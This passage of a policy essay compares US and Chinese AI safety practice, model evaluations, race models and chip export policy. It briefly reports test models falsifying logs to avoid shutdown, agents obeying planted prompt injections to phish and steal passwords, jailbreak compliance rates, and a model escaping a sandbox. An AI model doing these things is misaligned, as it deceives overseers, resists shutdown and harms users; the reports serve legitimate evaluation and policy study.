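| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
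| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1. The "risk assessment" column matters most for accidents, because it covers the tests companies have carried out for dangerous abilities, and all three Chinese companies failed it. None of the three had published a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. It also reports the view that leaving the gravest risks to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

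Future of Life Institute researchers found some useful preparation for incidents at Z.ai, and Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Both companies did better than Meta on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and incident records, and better than xAI overall. The case for an American lead looks much stronger if Anthropic or OpenAI is in front than if xAI is.

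The Index does not include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. There are also signs of change since June. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. The results of Concordia's own tests of frontier models are less encouraging. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

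Chinese researchers outside the companies have done more safety work, and they could advise a developer that wanted to be careful. Concordia AI's database lists more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors, published between April 2023 and November 2025. In one recent paper, a team from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and models that expected to be shut down falsified logs to keep running. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, but it made it more open.

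### Tests of Chinese models

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a foreign government can test them without asking the developer. CAISI, a US agency, has tested several. It can't be assumed to be neutral, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" when it published its first big study of DeepSeek in September 2025.

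That study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The gap on jailbreaks is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, though these models are now more than a year old.

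A newer test is easier to trust because Britain's AI Security Institute took part. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Moonshot's July 2026 model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the main figures. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 got 32.2% of the way to a working attack on average, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the American models did in 20 of the 41 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

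Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this hacking. The testers had to switch off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their hacking ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. In ordinary use, Kimi K3 may therefore be more helpful to a criminal, even though it is less capable at hacking.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (spring 2026) measured the model's ability and cost but not its safeguards. It places the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The model solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on, which is a reason to prefer its estimate. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suggests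 that CAISI may have a political agenda, noting that an independent index shows a steady gap while CAISI shows a widening one.

If the lag stays near eight months, hacking abilities that American companies now keep behind safeguards will be free to download within a year. In August 2026, Z.ai cited safety when it withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as American models. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believes no Chinese lab had publicly done this before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests, but it conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone with modest skill and computing power can usually retrain an open-weight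 model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Open weights have real benefits for defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. American companies publish open-weight models too, but Chinese companies publish their best or nearly best ones. If Chinese companies were ahead and kept doing this, defenders would get no warning before everyone had the world's most capable hacking tools. They might well stop once they were ahead, since giving a model away is more attractive to a company that is trying to catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) regards open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent and then charge them, and thinks the charging has already begun.

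### The two countries on five points

| | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding tests before release | None; CAISI tests by agreement | Yes for public services, mostly on political and social content |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary in the official guidance, though the Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report | Duties to report illegal output and network security incidents; coverage of other loss-of-control incidents unclear |
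| Independent audit | Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors | Optional outside assessments |
| Published company frameworks | All five American companies in the Index | None of the three Chinese companies in the Index |
| Freedom to criticise | Broad, with some pressure from employers | Room for technical and legal debate, but not for opposition to the Party |

China's reporting duties come from the 2023 rule and its general cybersecurity law. An AI company whose model broke into another firm's network would probably have to tell the authorities. It is less clear whether a company would have to report that a model had deceived its testers without doing damage, although safety researchers most want this kind of early warning.

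Neither China nor the United States requires independent audits of frontier models at the national level. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but The Straits Times found no Chinese proposal like Anthropic's to put independent monitors inside companies. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Unlike an auditor the company picks, a state assessor is independent of the company, but it would be little use against abuse of power because it is not independent of the government.

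The two countries differ most in the freedom to criticise. Chinese experts argue in public about AI law. Three groups of scholars have each drafted one, and the latest draft, from Nanjing University, would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and limit the state's own use of AI. Two articles in state media replied that it was too early for a single national law. But China Media Project notes that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and no Chinese newspaper could campaign against the Party's own use of AI. American critics don't face these limits. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over users' deaths, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could openly criticise Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Federal deregulation has left this American advantage mostly intact, and it helps against both accidents and abuse because reporters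 and courts are free to expose what a government would otherwise cover up.

### What outsiders cannot see

A low grade from the Future of Life Institute may mean that a Chinese company is careless about safety or only that it discloses little. The institute admits that it can't always tell which, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered its survey. Either company could be testing for dangerous capabilities and sharing the results only with the government. Chinese regulators publish lists of registered models but not the models' test results.

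Military work is even harder to see. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to links between Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny having military ties. The committee is a political body arguing for a position, and its fuller evidence may be in a classified annex. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is possible but hard for outsiders to check.

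Open weights make up for some of this secrecy. Outsiders can study Kimi K3 more closely than any closed American model, but they cannot learn from the weights what the model did during training or how its developer, Moonshot, uses it internally. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at the British AI Security Institute. The incident became public because British researchers were running the test, and if it had happened in Moonshot's own data centre, only Moonshot might know about it.

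## How a lead can buy time for safety, and how racing uses it up

If both keep going at full speed, a developer that is a year ahead is no more careful than one that is a week ahead. The protection an American lead offers therefore depends on its length and on how willing American companies and officials are to give up some of it by slowing down.

### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives the best-known account of how the leader would buy time for safety. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve each other very quickly. The leader may have to slow down at critical moments during it. It could stop for perhaps six months to get better evidence that its systems are safe, or it could carry on while moving much of its computing power from making systems more capable to aligning them. Either way, rivals would catch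 up a little, and the leader would "cash in" part of its lead, as he puts it. A six-month stop would use a quarter of the two-year lead he considers healthy.

There is a good argument for saving the extra time until AI systems are nearly superhuman. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set this argument out fairly. Alignment researchers need to study powerful systems because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful systems might also do much of the research themselves. Six months with a nearly superhuman model could therefore help more than six months several years earlier. But Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive during an intelligence explosion. If he is right, officials would be most afraid to use up their lead just when doing so would help safety most. A plan to slow down late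 would probably need a commitment made well in advance, such as a rule that training stops automatically if a model gets a certain test result.

A leader can also lose its extra time for safety if a rival steals its models. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and then get through the intelligence explosion first by taking less care.

### How much time there is

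If the United States is about eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated from a DeepSeek model in spring 2026, a six-month stop would use three quarters of the lead. If the gap is nearer two months, as DeepSeek's own figures suggested, the United States would fall behind well before the stop ended.

The lag of a Chinese open-weight model is only an indirect measure of the gap between the two countries' best systems. Companies in both countries have unreleased models, and even Z.ai, which is known for open release, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3. The gap also varies by task.

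If the United States paused, China could take more or less than eight months to close an eight-month lag. A follower can copy published methods and learn from the leader's products, but it would run out of things to copy as it approached the frontier. That would give the leader more than eight months, though theft could leave it with much less time.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any such lead lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for temporary speed. CAISI's later estimate is evidence that the lead did not disappear, though a benchmark percentage doesn't convert neatly into months. Abiri's point still holds for a lead of eight months. That is enough time for one long pause, but a country that has weakened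 its safety rules to gain the lead may have no plan for using it.

### A model of the race

The standard model of how competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
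- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much worse a rival's win is than one's own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

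When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team wins. Its safety equals its capability lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The formula follows from the choice facing the team in second place. If the gap is *g* and the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *g* to win, and that is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by cutting safety if *s* − *g* is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* is larger than *g*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *g*/*e*, but no further without giving the follower a reason to race.

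A wider gap between the top two teams lowers the risk of disaster, and greater enmity raises it. More competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information can be dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, their formulas give two teams a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% when everybody knows everything. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has more reason to think that a small cut in safety could decide the race than a team that can't tell where it stands.

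### The model applied to American companies

The model can show how competition inside the United States affects a national lead. In an example with invented numbers, the best American developer has a capability of 1, a second American developer has 0.98 and the best Chinese developer has 0.8, with *e* at 0.5 for all three.

If the American leader's only competitor were the Chinese developer, its lead would be 0.2 and it could sustain a safety level of 0.4. But it leads its American rival by only 0.02, which limits its safety level to 0.04. Because of this domestic competition, the US lead over China no longer allows any additional safety.

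A common domestic rule could recover the difference. If the law held both American companies to a safety level of 0.4, neither could undercut the other, and the Chinese developer would gain nothing by racing. A rule requiring 0.5 would be too strict, because the Chinese developer could then win with a safety level just under 0.3 and would prefer that to an American win.

| Domestic rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
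|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 0.04 | 96% |
| At least 0.4 | American | 0.4 | 60% |
| At least 0.5 | Chinese | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but in this comparison even the rule that makes the United States lose the race leaves a disaster less likely than having no rule. By losing, the United States would give up protection against Chinese abuse of power, which may matter more to some people than the difference in accident risk.

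This result depends on the Chinese developer having no close rival at home. With a second Chinese company at 0.78, the Chinese winner's safety also drops to 0.04. An overly strict American rule would then bring the same risk of accidents as no rule, and a Chinese company would also win. Since China has several strong developers, people who want American rules have good reason to care whether those rules would set American developers back by more than their lead.

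The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, but American companies may mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. If *e* between the two American companies were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a gap of 0.02 would be enough for a safety level of 0.4, and they wouldn't need the rule. Companies with billions of dollars at stake probably mind losing more than that, but nobody has measured it. The model also has one finish line and treats every precaution as a loss of speed, though some precautions, such as guarding an AI model against theft, help the leader stay ahead.

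### How dominance framing changes the race

Politicians can change *e*. Dominance framing raises it by describing a rival's win as intolerable to the country. In the example, with a national gap of 0.2, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the level of safety the leader can sustain from 0.4 to 0.25. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who believed that slogan would have an *e* of at least 1. The three fear that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

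In the derivation, the *follower's* enmity, meaning how much it dislikes losing, limits the leader's safety. American talk of dominance may therefore do much of its damage by making an American win look more threatening to Beijing. Brundage and Werner describe this effect without the mathematics. In their account, Chinese leaders have more room to take precautions if they believe that the United States won't use AI to interfere in other countries. If they see American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, they may cut corners on safety, merge their industry into a national champion or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

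Enmity in Washington matters for a different reason. In the model, the leader always takes as much safety as it can without losing, but a real government that cares mostly about winning may take less.

The administration's language fits dominance framing well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the July 2025 Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

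Others used this language before Trump's officials did. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China and that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet influenced policy much.

The administration's actions are less consistent than its words. The Action Plan also supported safety testing and research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as basing one's decisions about AI on the aim of getting there first. This means avoiding anything that slows one's own development and trying to slow everyone else's. Rendall and colleagues observe that the US government is not racing consistently in this sense, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.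 This combination is bad for safety because the talk of racing can alarm China while the chip sales shorten the US lead.

### The order that Trump called off

In May 2026 Trump had a chance to accept a small delay for the sake of safety. He had invited AI executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch him sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said he didn't like parts of the text. PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

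The draft asked for very little. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version that set up much the same voluntary testing as the order Trump later signed and also ruled out a compulsory licence. David Sacks reportedly telephoned Trump that morning to object that a voluntary review might become a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

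Other accounts make it doubtful that China was the main reason. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump in the hours before. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds the more ordinary explanation that several chief executives couldn't come. The episode shows that Trump was willing to cite protecting the lead in public as a reason for rejecting even a voluntary measure, but it doesn't prove that he weighed safety against the lead and chose the lead.

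The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before release. The United States leads China by about eight months, and it would lose much less than 90 days of that lead, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one.

Most of the cost would fall on the company, which would lose sales to any American competitor that stayed out of the scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge this cost. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, which might be more than the government's testers could handle. They still think the cost is worth bearing. The worked example has the same problem of a competitor who stays out. A rule that applied to every company would solve it, but the draft explicitly excluded such a rule.

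Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reports. It cut the maximum testing time from 90 days to 30. By signing it, he accepted some risk to the lead. His supporters were also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the May draft signed, and days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to require testing of advanced models.

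### Whether a race is worth winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument their opponents' claims that AGI is possible soon, that it could let its owner dominate everyone else, and that China is racing or will race. They still think racing is against American interests because it raises several catastrophic risks, including loss of control, a war to stop the leader, and misuse of AGI by whoever controls it. Even if one of these risks is exaggerated, the others are no smaller.

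Much of the dispute is about which game the two countries are playing. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. In the table, a higher number is better for the country making the choice. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and those for the trust dilemma are illustrative.

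| | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

The important change is that the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2, because a country racing alone may lose control of what it builds or provoke an attack before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman get this result from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat any army in the world, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to China. They also argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

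Katzke and Futerman also see a danger in a comfortable lead. A country can race without much risk of war if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project or think they can still win. Hiding such a large project is probably impossible, and a rival can hope to win only if the race is close. A lead long enough to leave time for safety might therefore be long enough to tempt China to attack American data centres. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, are less sure. They find it hard to imagine either nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless, though they think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

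Whoever controlled a winning system would also have unprecedented power at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, questions whether there is a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the two countries don't yet show the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States has more room for caution than its officials suppose. But Chinese companies can shorten the American lead through ordinary commercial competition, even if they aren't aiming at superintelligence.

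### The danger of falling behind

Aschenbrenner replies that holding back is dangerous too. He thinks the United States should assume that China will make an all-out effort once its leaders grasp what AGI means. If the United States then slowed down and a less careful Chinese project overtook it, the American precautions would protect no one. Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They write that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that when many actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everybody. The Chinese developers' failing grades for risk assessment make this worry harder to dismiss.

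This is a good argument against an American pause longer than the lead, but a much weaker one against a precaution that takes a few weeks or a common rule that stops American companies from cutting corners to beat each other. In the worked example, the United States can require anything up to 0.4 and still win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race. They doubt that China is certain to race and stress that its choice depends partly on what the United States does.

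## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

The usual argument against AI safety rules is that they would slow American developers down and let China catch up. How far this is true depends on the rule. A company can write a report for the government while it keeps training its next model, but a law that halted training would directly reduce the American lead.

### How rules could slow developers down

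Delay is the most serious worry because the lead is so short. If a rule added one month to the development of each model, and American companies each developed two models a year, one after the other, they would lose two months a year. No single delay would look alarming, but an eight-month lead would be gone in four years.

State laws could multiply the work of compliance. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. If two states' laws conflict, a company may have to build two versions of a product or leave one of the states. If a state lets users sue and insurers refuse to cover a product, that product can become too risky to sell anywhere. In its *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), Americans for Prosperity told Congress that this fragmentation threatens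 national security and asked for temporary preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) while Congress works on a national framework.

Large companies can also absorb costs that small ones can't. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. Google could easily pay €400,000, but a start-up with ten employees might decide to build something else. Investors who expect smaller markets and more lawsuits may also invest elsewhere.

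All of these harms are possible, but they would threaten the American lead only if they were large and fell on the companies at the frontier.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, has tried to put a number on the harm. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Extra tax revenue makes up $561 billion of this, which he calculates in three steps:

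1. He takes a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year by then.
2. He assumes that the gain builds up gradually from 2026, and that the government collects 17.3% of it in taxes.
3. He compares the result with the Congressional Budget Office's ordinary GDP forecast and credits the whole difference to preemption.

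The third step produces most of the $600 billion. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but Wagener attributes all of it to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to growth while state laws stood. Wagener himself writes only that state laws would push "most" of the benefit into the future. If state laws delayed a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue from preemption would be $56 billion.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20%, which together would save 3% on $1.3 trillion of professional services. He offers no evidence for the 20%. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had used a 25% productivity gain and a different growth forecast, and arrived at a total of $269 billion.

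Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the savings figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Neither version measures what any state law costs a company. Both concern how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, so even a correct figure would be weak evidence of whether American developers stay ahead of Chinese ones.

### What compliance would cost

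Estimates for particular rules are better evidence. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares California's new privacy rules with the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed for frontier developers under Biden's order. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to be required of at most 15 companies. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person.

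| Rule | Who it covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports on frontier models (never in force) | Up to 15 companies | 333 hours each a year |
| California risk assessments for personal data | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 120 hours each in the first year; about $207 million in total |
| California rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 240 to 360 hours each in the first year; about $835 million in total |

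The California rules are expensive mainly because they apply to so many businesses. Rinehart also estimates their ten-year cost at $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. These totals look about ten times too high, because the annual costs he quotes, discounted at his 2% rate, come to roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion over ten years.

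Industry groups, including CCIA, objected that the estimate of 5,000 hours for the federal reports was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested they would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the cost of a frontier training programme, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. All these numbers are forecasts, and Rinehart warns that such forecasts are often badly wrong, but the estimate for the federal reports could be wrong by a factor of ten without threatening the US lead.

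California and New York have both passed safety laws for frontier developers that differ but don't conflict much. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California gives a company 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* predicts that companies will follow California's law nationwide rather than keep different safety practices in different states. The concern that companies will face fifty different sets of rules is more plausible for consumer and employment laws, which cover many more products and uses.

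Reporting requirements are the least burdensome safety rules, though. An essay in favour of state laws, New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, calls the cost of regulation "trivial for trillion dollar companies", which is too sweeping. If a law required every developer to run filters against biological weapons, as Anthropic does, the filters would use chips that could do other work. Compulsory licensing could do more damage. If companies needed approval from an agency as small as CAISI before every release, a shortage of testers could delay them for months.

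### China's rules and China's progress

When China's rule on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to grow. Sheehan points out that China then largely caught up while under the most burdensome AI regulations in the world. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models were good enough to reduce the value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars.

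Some supporters of American regulation had expected China's rules to slow its AI development. In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks cited China's draft rule on generative AI as a sign that the country had priorities it would not sacrifice for AI leadership. It concluded that the United States was far enough ahead to adopt its own rules without losing its lead.

Sheehan gives much of the credit for China's progress to its researchers and to the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused it. He also thinks it helped that officials issued narrow rules quickly and revised them as they learned, instead of writing one comprehensive law, as the European Union did.

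China's experience is good evidence that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but weak evidence that regulation does no competitive harm. China is one country, and there is no way to observe how its AI industry would have developed without the rules. Sheehan himself records the early delays, and nobody knows what the companies that gave up on generative AI would have built.

China was also behind the United States, and a follower can copy methods that the leader has to discover. China's main rule doesn't cover internal work, so developers could keep training while they waited for approval. An American rule that held up training could therefore set developers back much more than the Chinese rule did. But no recent federal proposal of the kind Sheehan discusses comes close to what China requires.

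### Whether weaker rules make the country more secure

Abiri goes further and argues that deregulation harms national security. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. He says this view makes sense only if the US lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and racing ahead without them leaves the country safer.

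He rejects all three assumptions. On the cost of rules, he argues that clear ones reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of his evidence comes from environmental law, including a review of studies that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that regulation always hurts an industry, but an effect that is small for a car maker over a decade might still matter in a race measured in months.

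His security argument covers three periods. In the near term, he worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, models may guide groups with modest resources through making and spreading a biological weapon. In the long term, competing developers may release systems that nobody can control. He argues that at each stage, a government that has given up safety tests, checks on DNA orders and legal liability has fewer ways to protect its people.

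Someone who favours deregulation could use Abiri's first point against his third. If Chinese developers are only months behind and publish their models' weights, an American rule can keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only a few months. The United States might do better to use that time building defences, since a model that finds software flaws can also help people fix them. Its armed forces would still need AI at least as good as China's.

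This reply is fairly convincing against rules that only restrict who can use a model, but much less so against outside testing, incident reports and protection from theft. If a dangerous ability will be free to download in eight months, officials need to know about it as early as possible. The reply also doesn't address the risk of an American model escaping its own developer's control, which could happen with no Chinese model involved.

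Few officials would defend the Regulation Sacrifice in the extreme form that Abiri attacks, and the Trump administration has kept some testing and research. His argument is more useful against the idea that every safety rule is a concession to China.

### Computing power, capital and talent

Sheehan thinks AI policy matters far less to the race than capital, research talent and computing power. Development costs support his view. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for a quarter to half. The cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Spending $800,000 on reporting makes very little difference to a budget growing that fast.

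American companies have far more capital and computing power than Chinese ones, and Sheehan thinks this has helped them regain some of their advantage over the past year. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, but many of them have worked in the United States. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security as saying that over half of China's best AI undergraduates came to the United States for graduate school. More than 90% of the Chinese students who earned a doctorate there stayed. If that is still roughly true, a change in visa policy could affect the lead more than a reporting rule would.

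Computing power is easier for Washington to control because American companies design the best AI chips. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two Republican committee chairmen concluded that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American advantage. They had just come from a classified briefing, so the public can't check their evidence, but their conclusion fits the cost figures.

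### Selling chips to China

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much better AI chip than the United States had previously let them have. Five months later, he cited the American lead as a reason for calling off the May 2026 testing order.

In January, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for semiconductor exports to China and began judging each application separately, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The seller must show that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.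 The government planned to take a 25% fee.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale to China of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, about a quarter of what companies had asked to sell. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports that officials approved 21 of the 54 applications, returned nine without a decision, refused one and were still reviewing 23. ByteDance and Tencent each got permission to buy 150,000 chips. Four of the approved buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

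None of these chips had shipped by 11 May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing's reluctance may be part of the reason, since David Sacks said in January that China was "rejecting" the chip. The sales have probably done little to reduce the American lead so far, but the administration was prepared to allow many more.

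The administration had several reasons for allowing chip sales to China. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a calculation that H200 sales could slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained unavailable to China.

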